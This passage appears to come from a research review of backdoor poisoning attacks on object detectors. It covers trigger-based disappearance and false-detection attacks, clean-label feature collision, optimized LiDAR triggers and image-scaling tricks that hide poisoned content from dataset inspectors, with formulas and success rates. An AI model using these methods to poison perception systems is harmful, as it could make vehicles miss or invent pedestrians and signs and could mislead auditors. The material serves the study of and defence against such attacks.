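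The table gives success rates in percent for an attack that deletes the boxes of triggered signs and for BadDet+. "Fixed" means the trigger had the same position on the sign in training and testing, and "random" means its position varied in both. The "real signs" columns show results for the detectors from the "fixed" columns on recordings of signs with physical triggers attached.

| Detector | Deleted boxes, fixed | Deleted boxes, random | Deleted boxes, real signs | BadDet+, fixed | BadDet+, random | BadDet+, real signs |
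|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0 | 27.5 | 14.5 | 93.8 | 83.7 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 62.0 |
| DINO | 94.4 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 97.8 | 92.3 | 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1 | 17.3 | 35.5 | 93.0 | 87.1 | 65.6 |

Varying the trigger's position roughly halved the success of deleting boxes on FCOS and cut it by almost three quarters on YOLOv5. These detectors had seen triggers in varied positions during training, so the lower scores reflect a rule that is harder to learn. Align adds another difficulty because its training images never show a trigger on an object.

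### From pasted to printed triggers

The recordings of real signs come from Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who tested physical triggers on traffic signs and cars in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*. They found that the usual method of digitally pasting triggers into training images does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, even though it works on image classifiers.

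Doan and colleagues report that their test set has 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. For the traffic signs, they fixed a phone to a car's dashboard and filmed from 10 to 60 meters away while driving past at 30 to 80 km/h. The triggers were ordinary objects, such as a Post-it note or a flower sticker, at the top or bottom of the sign. In some videos, the note was outside the sign. For the cars, they put stickers on the roofs and filmed from a drone 20 meters up. Light and viewing angle varied between videos.

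In a test where a car drives toward a stop sign, the change in the trigger's apparent size alone makes it hard for a backdoor to work. A sticker looks six times as wide from 10 meters as from 60, so a detector that responds to one trigger size would respond during only part of the approach. The backdoor also has to keep working, because if the sign disappears in a third of the frames, the car still detects it in the other two thirds.

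Doan and colleagues responded with their own attack, Morphing. Their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, lists six kinds of signs that detectors missed when the trigger was on them, including stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs. When Dunnett and colleagues retested Morphing on the real signs, it hid only 8% to 55% of them, depending on the detector. They had adapted it to hide signs of any class, which may have weakened it. Align also looked much weaker in their tests.

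These sign tests mostly concern label-changing attacks, such as the zero-size attack. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* reports that this attack works in physical settings, but in the retest it hid between 0.5% and 38% of the real signs. Doan and colleagues state that Morphing can also work with clean annotations, so correct boxes don't rule out a physical attack. But Morphing inserts extra objects into training scenes, so it differs greatly from scattering patches over the background.

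Other researchers have tried to close the gap by adding more variation to training. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) fits the trigger to the size of the object, to imitate changes in distance, and trains the detector against simulated physical disturbances. Liu and colleagues used photographs of a mug from several angles as their trigger, reasoning that cameras pick up a solid object more reliably than a faint pattern, but they still inserted the mug into the images digitally. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) collected about 11,800 real images and video frames in which T-shirts and hats serve as triggers.

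The most direct evidence on Align is in *Detector Collapse* (2024), which reports that fixed-pattern triggers rarely work in real-world scenes and names Align as one of the attacks that rely on them. It too proposes a competing attack, with everyday objects such as a basketball as triggers. But its finding fits the retest on COCO, where Align lost more than a third of its success when the trigger's size differed from the one used in training.

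## How do triggers on correctly boxed objects create false detections?

In Align's generation attack, Cheng and colleagues pick a target class and paste the trigger at the center of every training object of that class, without changing any boxes or labels. If the class were "bicycle", the street image would get one trigger, in the middle of the bicycle, and its annotation file would still correctly list one person and one bicycle. After training, the attacker puts the trigger on bare road, and the detector should report a bicycle there.

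Unlike the label-changing version by Chan and colleagues, Align never shows the network a trigger without a real object behind it.

The target class in the main experiment was "hair dryer", and the trigger was the same opaque 30-pixel noise patch as in the disappearance attack. Cheng and colleagues put the patch on every hair dryer in COCO, which altered about 190 training images, or 0.16% of the total. To test the attack, they pasted the patch into regions where the poisoned detector had reported nothing and checked whether a "hair dryer" box appeared.

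| Detector | Attack success | Success on clean detector | mAP, clean detector | mAP, poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 99.1 | 0 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 96.3 | 0 | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| DETR | 94.2 | 0 | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.9 | 0.4 | 40.3 | 40.2 |

DETR resisted the disappearance attack better than the other detectors, but it doesn't resist this attack any better than they do. Its loss may explain the difference. A trigger in the background gives DETR only an indirect training signal, while a hair dryer marked with the trigger has a ground-truth box, which training matches to one of DETR's output slots.

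The near-zero results on clean detectors show that the patch doesn't look like a hair dryer by itself. They are also partly due to the choice of class, because a detector trained on so few hair dryers will rarely report one by mistake. If the target were "person", ordinary false alarms would probably raise the baseline.

These figures come from only one group, because Dunnett and colleagues left the generation attack out of their retest. Their objection to fixed trigger sizes applies here too, since the patch was 30 pixels wide in both training and testing.

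### When does a false box count?

A false detection has no true box to compare it with, so the usual IoU test doesn't work. Cheng and colleagues count a success when a box of the target class appears "around the trigger location", with no minimum overlap. Requiring the box to match the trigger would make little sense, because the network was trained on boxes drawn around whole hair dryers. For example, a box of 120 by 90 pixels centered on the 30-pixel patch would have an IoU with the patch of 900 / 10,800, or 0.08, which is below any common threshold.

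The loose rule can't explain the high success rates, because clean detectors almost never passed the same test. But it hides differences that would matter on a road, since a small false box and one that fills the lane both count as one success.

The success rate also depends on the confidence cutoff. Parsons and Li put clusters of points on pedestrians and cyclists in laser scans, and counted a success if the detector missed the original object and detected a car within a few meters of the cluster. On one of their two detectors, randomly arranged clusters succeeded 56.5% of the time at a cutoff of 0.1 and 8.0% of the time at 0.5. Cheng and colleagues give a single success rate for each detector, which doesn't show how confident the detectors were in the false hair dryers.

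### Trigger size, blending and class

Cheng and colleagues varied the attack on YOLOv3 one feature at a time:

| Variation | Attack success (%) | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 30 × 30 noise, opaque, hair dryer | 99.1 | 43.4 |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 97.7 | 42.1 |
| 10 × 10 pixels | 86.0 | 43.7 |
| Copyright mark instead of noise | 93.5 | 42.1 |
| Melon pattern instead of noise | 95.1 | 42.9 |
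| Blended at 80% | 99.7 | 42.8 |
| Blended at 50% | 95.3 | 43.1 |
| Toaster as target | 98.3 | 42.8 |
| Scissors as target | 99.6 | 43.2 |

Shrinking the trigger to 10 pixels had the largest effect. A small pattern may be harder to recognize. It also covers less of the hair dryer, so more of the object's natural features remain visible and compete with the trigger in training.

An opaque 30-pixel patch could completely cover a small hair dryer, and Cheng and colleagues describe no minimum size for the objects they marked. Someone checking such an image would see a box labeled "hair dryer" around a square of noise. The annotation would be unchanged, but it would no longer match what the image shows, and the network would learn directly to detect noise as a hair dryer. If many of the marked objects were that small, part of the attack's success came from images that weren't clean.

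### Why a rare class helps

Hair dryers are so rare that an attacker can mark all of them by changing very few images. Every hair dryer in the training data then has a trigger, so the network can fit that data without learning what a hair dryer looks like without the trigger.

A detector trained this way might miss ordinary hair dryers, as the additive model predicts. Cheng and colleagues don't report accuracy for this class separately, and a fall in its average precision from 40 to zero would lower mAP by only 0.5 points. If hair dryers are as rare in the validation set as in the training set, about eight of its 5,000 images contain one, so an owner who checked the class separately would have few images to test.

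Marking every object also requires access to every image of the class. Someone who posts altered pictures online can't edit the hair dryers in other people's photographs. If a developer collected 190 marked pictures this way and already had 190 unmarked ones, only half the pictures of that class would carry the trigger. The attack as tested therefore suits a contractor who handles the whole dataset better than someone who can only post pictures online. The disappearance attack doesn't require this access, because the attacker can place triggers on any available backgrounds.

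### Would it work for people or cars?

Cheng and colleagues warn that a falsely detected pedestrian on a highway could make a car brake or swerve, but they didn't test the attack with "person" as the target. Their three target classes were rare household objects, and they marked every example of each. People appear in roughly half of COCO's training images, so marking all of them would require altering around 59,000 pictures.

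An attacker who marked only some people should do much worse, because the network would still have to recognize the others without a trigger. If a tenth of the people carry a trigger, then in the additive model it gets at most a tenth as much reinforcement as a person's natural features. When those features supply the full rise of 8, the trigger supplies at most 0.8, but 4 is required to cause a false detection of a person on bare road. The trigger could reach 4 only if it were at least five times as easy to learn as the features.

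Experiments on classifiers suggest that putting triggers on only part of the target class weakens the attack but doesn't always defeat it. Turner and colleagues mostly failed with triggers on a quarter of the class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the same simple attack on CIFAR-10 with triggers on no more than half of the target class. Adding the trigger to test images lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 72%, so most triggered images still got the right label.

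In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a trigger that detectors report as a person. They placed it on ten different backgrounds, and three detectors reported it with high confidence on all of them, while their confidence in real people and dogs varied widely. This shows that a detector can learn to report a small patch as a person. However, the paper's supplementary material describes the attack as Chan and colleagues' version, which uses false boxes to teach the detector this mistake.

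Parsons and Li kept their labels correct and used a common class, "car". They marked one car in each of 16 scans, out of 3,260, and their main detector then identified 73% of triggered pedestrians and cyclists as cars. This is weaker evidence that partial marking can work than it seems, because they had first optimized the trigger, a cluster of points, until a separate, unpoisoned detector identified it as a car. Other detectors might therefore respond to it even without poisoning. Their comparison with random clusters can't separate this effect from that of poisoning, because they planted the random clusters in the training data too. Their clusters also sat on real pedestrians and cyclists, whereas a generation attack has to produce an object where there is none.

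### Learning speed and two triggers at once

Cheng and colleagues attribute the generation attack's slightly slower learning to the simple textures of many backgrounds, but it could also be due to having fewer examples. At a poison rate of 10%, with five triggers per image, the disappearance attack uses about 59,000 triggers in each pass through the data. The generation attack, which places triggers on hair dryers, uses roughly 200. Given this roughly 300-fold difference, it is surprising that the generation attack was only slightly slower. Each marked hair dryer must affect training far more than each trigger on a wall or in the sky. This makes sense because the network already classifies most background correctly, while a rare object it fails to recognize produces a large loss.

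When Cheng and colleagues planted both backdoors in one detector, the noise patch created false objects 98.7% of the time, almost as often as when they planted its backdoor alone. The detector must have learned to tell the patch from the copyright mark, which made objects disappear. If it had learned only to notice pasted squares, it would have learned from the marks in the background that such squares mean "no object", and the noise patch on bare road would have created no false objects.

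### Could ordinary objects have the same effect?

The trigger can be an everyday object. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some ImageNet cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier toward "cat". They argue that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes such a trigger from a natural feature.

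If so, some datasets may contain triggers that nobody planted. A detector would learn such a trigger only if an object appeared often inside the boxes of one class and rarely outside them. A bicycle saddle is a plausible candidate because it lies inside the bicycle's box and is rarely seen elsewhere. The road under the wheels is a poor candidate because most road lies outside the boxes and counts as background. An attacker who found a suitable object could use it without altering the training data.

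Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear alongside others. They found candidates such as jeans, wheels and chairs, but still had to change labels to turn these objects into triggers. For example, they could select pictures of guitars with jeans in view and relabel them as the attacker's class. Classifiers trained on such data from Open Images gave the attacker's label to 68% of test images with the trigger, compared with 0% for classifiers trained without the backdoor.

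That 0% doesn't rule out natural triggers. It shows that jeans don't produce a label the attacker picked arbitrarily, but it doesn't show whether jeans alone would make a classifier predict a guitar. Wenger and colleagues also looked for objects that appear with many classes, whereas a natural version of Align's attack needs an object tied to only one.

Other work on classifiers has found links of this kind. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that for some ImageNet classes, a feature that often appears with the object is enough to produce the class label when the object is absent. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of a picture with a ski mask and mountains but no skis, which a model labels "ski".

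The evidence for detectors is weaker. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) reports that a detector trained on COCO partly relies on features of other objects when it detects people. This shows that other objects contribute to correct detections, but not that they can create false ones.

Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, did observe false boxes. They trained three detectors to find 22 bicycle parts in photographs, using only the parts that were present, and then tested them on bicycles with missing parts. Faster R-CNN detected 14% of the missing parts, and YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, detected about 20%, counting boxes that had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the place where the part should have been. Some of these parts were covered rather than absent and may have been partly visible, so the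 true rates of false detection could be lower. The bicycles also stood in similar poses, which made the position of a missing wheel or saddle easy to guess. The cue here is the rest of the bicycle around the false box, whereas Align's trigger sits inside the box and works on an empty road.

A natural trigger would probably work best if it looked the same every time. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors recognize stop signs with unusually steady confidence across different backgrounds, much as they do artificial triggers. They attribute this to the signs' uniform shape and color. A manufacturer's logo that appeared on most of the hair dryers in a dataset, and on nothing else, would come close to the pattern that Cheng and colleagues pasted in by hand.

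## Can correctly labeled data make a detector report the wrong class?

A misclassification attack has to make the detector report the wrong class for a real object. If the bicycle in the street image carries the trigger, the detector must report, for example, a person instead of a bicycle. A label-changing attack trains this swap directly by labeling triggered bicycles "person". An attacker who keeps the labels correct can put the trigger only on real people. This trains the network to associate the trigger with "person", but not to stop recognizing bicycles.

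In the additive model, changing an object's class is harder than creating a false object. Suppose a bicycle scores +4 for "bicycle" and −4 for "person". In Faster R-CNN and DETR, class probabilities must sum to one, so the trigger has to raise the "person" score above the "bicycle" score, which means adding more than 8. A false detection on bare road needs only 4. If training raises the "person" score of real people from −4 to +4 and stops there, even a trigger that supplies the whole increase adds only 8, which produces a tie.

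YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 score each class separately, so a trigger that adds more than 4 to the "person" score produces a "person" box but leaves the "bicycle" score at +4, and the detector reports both. To complete the swap, the trigger must also lower the "bicycle" score by more than 4. Training on correct labels does little to teach the detector this, because the people who carry the trigger in the training images already score low for "bicycle".

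Putting both of Align's triggers on one bicycle wouldn't obviously help either, because the disappearance trigger trains the network to detect nothing there, which works against the new class as much as the old one. Cheng and colleagues tested only disappearance and generation.

### Feature collision

Work on image classifiers offers two ways around the missing example. The older one is feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used to make a network misread one chosen photograph. A classifier's last layer doesn't work on pixels. It works on features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. The attacker takes a picture t that the network should get wrong, such as a fish, and a picture b from another class, such as a dog. The attacker then looks for an image x that minimizes

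‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term pulls the features toward the fish, and the second keeps the pixels close to the dog. A person correctly labels the result "dog". During training, the last layer has to move its boundary so that this odd dog falls on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer. A single altered image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 points on average. They point out that this network had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit any altered image exactly.

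The attack failed when the researchers let every layer train. The network adjusted its early layers until an altered frog had the features of a frog again, and it still classified the target airplane as an airplane. The researchers then used 50 altered images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and the attack worked about 60% of the time for one pair of classes.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) extends the idea from one photograph to objects carrying a trigger. The attacker alters pictures of the target class until their features match those of other objects with the trigger pasted on. In the street image, the attacker would alter the person until the network's features resembled those of a bicycle with a sticker. The altered person would then take the place of a triggered bicycle labeled "person", which correct labels rule out. The trigger would never appear in the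 training data.

### Why collision is hard to carry over to detectors

According to *TransCAB*, feature collision works only if the attacker knows the network that computes the features and later training does not change that network much, which rules out detectors trained from scratch. Starting from pretrained weights is not enough, because Shafahi and colleagues' single altered frog image failed in an experiment that also started from them. Whether the attack can work depends mainly on whether the developer freezes the early layers.

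Feature collision is fragile even on classifiers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced it with a 92% success rate, which fell to 51% when they trained with random flips and crops, as most developers do. The hidden-trigger version's success rate dropped from 69% to as low as 18% on a more common type of network. They also found that some supposedly clean images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognizable. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes feature collision as brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network and training settings.

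Scenes with many objects should make the attack harder. The attacker has only one set of features to match in a classifier, which processes the whole picture at once, but a detector computes features for thousands of overlapping regions, often at several scales. The altered person would have to resemble a triggered bicycle in every region that might produce a detection, even after training resizes the image. Nearby objects also influence those features. This is a prediction from how detectors work, and no experiment here measures the size of the effect.

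Gradient matching, a newer method, does not need fixed features. It alters images so that training on them moves the network's weights in the same direction as training on mislabeled images with the trigger would. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, describes gradient matching as effective against classifiers trained from scratch, but the paper tests feature collision only with an attacker who knows the pretrained network.

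*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient matching with feature matching, a form of collision, using real objects as triggers. In face recognition, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses meant to make the network mistake one person for another. At the stronger of two alteration levels, gradient matching succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. Feature matching succeeded at most about 30% of the time for four of the five pairs of people. When the trigger was a tennis ball photographed with a cat, gradient matching succeeded at most 36% of the time.

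Dao and colleagues think the sunglasses worked better because they hide the eyes and nose, while a tennis ball leaves the cat's features visible. This matches the two-part problem in detectors, since sunglasses, unlike a small sticker on a bicycle, do some of the suppressing by themselves.

### Triggers that strengthen a class

The second idea is to design the trigger instead of altering the objects. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, look for a pattern that acts like an extra dose of a class's natural features, for example a bird's. Using a substitute network, they search for the faint pattern δ that minimizes

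Σ L(f(x + δ), bird)

over pictures x of birds, where L is the loss and f is now the substitute network's prediction. The pattern makes birds look even more like birds to the network. They add it to a few bird pictures in the training set and, at test time, add a stronger version to pictures of other things.

On CIFAR-10, adding the pattern to 25 of the 50,000 training images made the classifier label 97% of test images from other classes as "bird". Two arbitrary triggers on the same number of correctly labeled images had success rates of 1.4% and 2.6%. Arbitrary triggers exceeded 90% only when they were added to 70% of the bird training images, which also lowered accuracy on ordinary birds from 94% to around 85%. The additive model predicts this trade-off. Narcissus also worked when the substitute and victim models had different designs, with success rates between 82% and 100%.

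But a pattern built from a class's own features might push pictures toward that class in any network, even an unpoisoned one. An input that fools an unpoisoned model is called an adversarial example, and making one requires no access to the training data. Zeng and colleagues report success rates below 0.5% for an unpoisoned network, but they don't specify which trigger they tested it with.

Align uses neither of these ideas. Cheng and colleagues paste fixed patterns, such as random noise, and optimize nothing, although Parsons and Li describe the method as matching the features of poisoned images to those of the target class. The "aligning" in Cheng and colleagues' title means placing triggers where the detector already learns to expect background or an object.

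### Mirage: pedestrians and cyclists that register as cars

Parsons and Li apply the Narcissus idea to LiDAR, a sensor that sweeps laser pulses over its surroundings and times their reflections. A scan produces a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. A LiDAR detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the cloud.

Parsons and Li's attack, Mirage, starts with a substitute detector that recognizes only cars. They train it on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and then on cars from KITTI, the dataset they attack. The trigger begins as 250 random points in a ball two meters across. An optimization program moves the points until the substitute confidently reports a car at the trigger's location. They deliberately give the program no information about the shape of a car.

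Parsons and Li then add the trigger to one correctly labeled car in each of 16 scans, or 0.5% of the KITTI training set. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) argues that the choice of images to poison can matter as much as the trigger's design, but Parsons and Li use the first 16 scans in their list. Their main victim model is PointPillars, a detector that sorts points into vertical columns. They take a version already trained on KITTI and train it further on the poisoned set.

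The test places the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. A misclassification counts only if the detector loses the original object and reports a car within three meters of the trigger. Reported cars that match a real car nearby don't count. This is stricter than the usual tests that Dunnett and colleagues criticize. If the detector loses the original object and reports no car, the result counts as a disappearance. Total disruption is the sum of misclassifications and disappearances.

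For comparison, Parsons and Li repeated the whole procedure with a ball of random points. The figures below are percentages, except the change in mAP, which is in points. The SECOND rows come from a second detector under different settings.

| Detector | Trigger | Pedestrian to car | Cyclist to car | Mean misclassification | Mean disappearance | Total disruption | Change in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
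| PointPillars | Random | 29 | 55 | 42 | 58 | 100 | −7.7 |
| PointPillars | Optimized | 63 | 83 | 73 | 26 | 99 | −6.1 |
| SECOND | Random | 47 | 66 | 56.5 | 27.5 | 84 | −6.0 |
| SECOND | Optimized | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | 27 | 74.5 | −5.3 |

On PointPillars, optimizing the trigger raised the rate at which the detector misclassified pedestrians and cyclists as cars from 42% to 73%. It didn't make the detector fail to recognize more of them, because the random ball already made it fail on all of them.

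### A backdoor, or an object that fools any detector?

The trigger's size and density, rather than a backdoor, might explain the near-total disruption. At test time, Parsons and Li copy each trigger point four times, which puts 1,000 extra points on the victim. Pedestrians reflect few laser pulses, and the dense ball of points is two meters across, bigger than a person, so any detector might miss a pedestrian inside it. Cheng and colleagues set a minimum object size to guard against this kind of effect.

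The false cars could also appear without poisoning, since Parsons and Li designed the trigger to fool an unpoisoned detector. Showing the trigger to an unpoisoned PointPillars would test this. Parsons and Li show that detector working correctly on ordinary scenes, but they don't report testing it with the trigger.

In their face experiment, Dao and colleagues found that sunglasses caused the wrong identification 26% of the time for one pair of people, even with no trigger images in the training data. They suspect this happened because the second person's eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses. Without this baseline check, all of those errors would have appeared to come from a backdoor.

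Some evidence suggests that poisoning contributes to misclassification. Parsons and Li tried 360 combinations of poison rate, trigger radius and point density on PointPillars. Misclassification generally rose with the poison rate, leveled off at poison rates of around 5–10%, and reached at most 83%. The poison rate shouldn't matter if the trigger worked equally well on any detector, poisoned or not. But the lowest rate they tried was 0.1%, or three scans, so the results don't show how often the trigger causes misclassification without poisoning. Total disruption varied much less across the combinations, as one would expect if the ball itself hides the object.

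Two other details make it less likely that a learned backdoor is the whole explanation. First, the random ball reached 42%. Zeng and colleagues found that arbitrary triggers on a handful of correctly labeled images almost never work, so it is odd that a random one did so well after appearing in 16 scans. Perhaps a dense lump of points already looks a little like a car. Second, PointPillars was already good at detecting cars before the extra training, so most of the 16 marked cars should have done little to teach it the trigger.

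The 6.1-point drop in clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because Parsons and Li compare the poisoned detector with the official version of PointPillars, which hadn't gone through the extra training. They attribute nearly all of the drop to that training because the detector trained with the random trigger lost even more, but that detector was poisoned too. The grid supports their explanation better, since the loss there stayed between about 5 and 9 points whatever the poison rate.

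Giving a PointPillars the same extra training on unaltered scans would help answer both questions. Testing its accuracy would show how much the extra training lowers accuracy, and showing it the trigger would reveal how many of the false cars appear without poisoning. Until someone does this, the 73% is an upper limit on what the backdoor contributed in that run, and the true contribution could be most of that or very little.

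### What the other Mirage tests add

Parsons and Li compared the ball with a trigger with the proportions of a car, using 250 points for each and a poison rate of 2%. The ball caused misclassification 61% of the time, compared with 26% for the car-shaped trigger. Total disruption was 97% for the ball and 44% for the car-shaped trigger. The false cars caused by the ball appeared right at the trigger, while those caused by the car-shaped trigger were typically 7.7 meters away.

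The two triggers differ in more than shape, because the optimization for the car-shaped trigger also used information about car dimensions. Parsons and Li argue that this information should have helped the car-shaped trigger, which makes the ball's advantage more striking. They attribute that advantage to the ball's density and to its looking the same from every side. Density would also help a trigger that merely swamps the object, so this test doesn't settle whether the network learned anything from the poisoned scans.

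The ball scored 61% here and 73% in the main test, even though this test used four times as many poisoned scans, which hints at how much the results vary. Parsons and Li trained each detector only once, with a single random seed. With 200 test objects, the 31-point gap between the random and optimized triggers has a standard error of about 5 points, so the choice of test objects can't explain it. Random variation in training might explain part of the gap, but measuring how much would require repeated runs. The main setting is also favorable to the attack, since the median misclassification rate across all settings with the same point density was 33%.

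The results on SECOND are weaker, even though Parsons and Li loosened the conditions. They poisoned 10% of the scans, used a larger and denser trigger, accepted cars up to five meters away, and made it easier for the original object to count as lost. The optimized trigger still did worse than the random one at a confidence cutoff of 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.5 it did better, but succeeded in only 25.5% of cases, compared with 8.0% for the random trigger. Optimization therefore seems to produce false car detections with higher confidence on SECOND.

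Parsons and Li suggest the difference comes from how the detectors handle height. PointPillars squeezes each vertical column of points into one cell, so a shapeless lump can look like a car seen from above. SECOND divides the column into small blocks and so keeps more of the vertical structure that a car has and the lump lacks.

Unlike these simulated triggers, a real object would block some of the laser pulses that would otherwise reach the things behind it, and it would return fewer points the farther away it was. The simulated trigger has 1,000 points at any distance. Parsons and Li present a design that someone could build, with 30 small reflectors on a thin frame that fits on a bicycle rack, but it is about 40 centimeters across and comes from a trigger meant to make objects disappear. In their tests, misclassification stayed low until the ball's radius reached one meter, and a ball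 that size would be conspicuous and hard to carry.

### Camera-based detectors

No published experiment appears to have made a camera-based detector report the wrong class by poisoning it with images whose boxes and labels stay correct throughout training. The literature is scattered, so such an experiment may exist under another name. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, cites Chan and colleagues' label-changing attacks on detectors, and gives action recognition in video as an example of clean-label poisoning beyond still images. Parsons and Li mention physical and clean-label attacks on cameras that classify traffic lights or find lane markings, but neither task involves drawing boxes around objects. *TransCAB* makes a camera-based detector report a person as a dining table, but its labels become wrong once software shrinks the images.

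The closest camera result for an optimized trigger comes from Zeng and colleagues, who designed a small square patch, added it to 50 correctly labeled bullfrog pictures, and trained a classifier on the set. When they displayed the patch on a phone in front of a camera, the classifier changed its answer to "bullfrog". A white square and a patch of random noise had no such effect on classifiers trained with them. They published this as a video, without a success rate. A classifier gives one answer for the whole view, so the patch only had to change that answer. In a detector, it would have to override the true class of the object it sat on, in every overlapping region that might still report that object.

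## What if the boxes are correct only until the image is resized?

Align never trains the network on an object that carries the trigger but has no box, because the annotation would be wrong. *TransCAB* does, but the object appears only after the photograph has passed inspection. Shrinking the photograph to the detector's input size reveals a person in the trigger T-shirt, which is blue with a cartoon bear. This person has no box, so training treats them as background. In a second version of the attack, the person has a box with the wrong class.

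The network therefore does train on a false label. Once the image is shrunk, the attack is much the same as in *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), which used the same kind of T-shirt. In that study, the researchers filmed volunteers and drew a box around everyone except the wearer. An auditor could see that omission in the original pictures, whereas *TransCAB* hides it until the image is resized.

### How shrinking can ignore most of a picture

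Suppose a row of ten pixels from a gray road, each with a brightness of 120 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), is shrunk to two pixels. Bilinear scaling in OpenCV, a widely used imaging library, computes each new pixel in a row from the two old pixels nearest to a sampling point. When the row shrinks by a factor of exactly five, the sampling points fall exactly on the third and eighth pixels, and the other eight have no effect. If an attacker changes the third pixel to 20 and the eighth to 30, eight of the ten pixels in the large row still show the road, but the small row contains only the attacker's two values.

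In this case, shrinking a photograph from 2,080 by 2,080 pixels to 416 by 416, a common input size for YOLOv4, uses only about 173,000 of its 4.3 million pixels. That is one pixel in 25, because the image shrinks fivefold in each direction. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the network's entire input. A person looking at the full-size photograph sees the changed pixels as isolated specks among many unchanged ones.

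*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) shows when this is possible. If a picture shrinks by a factor β in each direction and the scaling method combines σ neighboring pixels in each direction, the share of original pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². For bilinear scaling in OpenCV, σ is 2, so the limit at a factor of five is 16%. The exact alignment in the example reduces the share to 4%. The attack gets easier as the photograph gets larger, and the attacker chooses its size.

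### Hiding one picture inside another

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced image-scaling attacks, and *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) used them to hide triggers in the training pictures of classifiers. Hiding the trigger did not make the backdoor less effective. *TransCAB* applies the same optimization to detectors:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

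S is the large picture that the inspector should see, T is the small picture that the network should receive, and Δ is the change to S. The attacker looks for the Δ with the smallest sum of squares that keeps every pixel of the shrunken S + Δ within ε of T. In the ten-pixel row, S is 120 everywhere and T's two pixels are 20 and 30. With ε = 0, the solution lowers the third pixel by 100 and the eighth by 90. With ε = 5, it lowers them by 95 and 85, which is slightly harder to see but reproduces T less exactly.

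*TransCAB* shows both trade-offs. When the large picture was only three times the size of the small one, the hidden person was faintly visible on close inspection, but at five times the size the person was much harder to see. With ε = 5, the shrunken picture had visible flaws.

### Why the two pictures must match

The boxes shrink along with the picture, so they have to fit both versions. In the street image, the attacker starts with the small picture, which shows the person, the bicycle and someone in the T-shirt. The attacker then makes a larger copy and erases the wearer with an inpainting tool, which fills the gap with plausible background. The boxes for the original person and the bicycle are correct in both pictures. To make the detector report the wearer as a dining table, the attacker instead puts a dining table in the wearer's place in the large picture and labels it correctly, so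 that after shrinking, the box labeled "dining table" surrounds the wearer.

*TransCAB* also tried the attack on YOLOv4 with an unrelated photograph as the visible picture. The disappearance attack hid the wearer about as often as before, but other people in the same frame also vanished, and objects such as bicycles usually did too. None of the objects in the hidden pictures had a matching box, so the network learned to report nothing when the T-shirt was present. The misclassification attack succeeded almost 0% of the time because the "dining table" box no longer surrounded the wearer.

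### An earlier attack on lane detection

An attacker targeting a lane detector may want the resized image to contradict its annotation completely. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned systems that output points along the lane boundaries instead of boxes. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones in the adjacent lane, one standing and one lying on its side. They took a correctly annotated photograph of a right-hand bend and hid in it a photograph of a left-hand bend with the cones. When the image was shrunk, it showed the left-hand bend, but the annotation still described the right-hand one.

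The attack alters each photograph to minimize the sum of two distances, one between the altered and original photographs and the other between the altered photograph after shrinking and the hidden picture. It was tested on images from TuSimple, a highway dataset with 3,626 training images, and error was measured as the angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel. With the cones in view, four poisoned lane detectors were off by 21° to 35° on average, compared with 0.7° to 4.3° for unpoisoned ones. Without the cones, poisoning changed the average error by at most 0.2°. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into the trees.

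It is less clear that the altered photographs would have passed inspection. Han and colleagues call them visually indistinguishable from the originals but don't describe a test with human viewers. One of their lane detectors shrinks images to 640 by 360 pixels, half the width and height of TuSimple's pictures, with a method that combines four pixels in each direction. At that ratio, the method uses every pixel. According to the analysis in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, the hidden road should therefore show through unless the attacker enlarged the photographs first.

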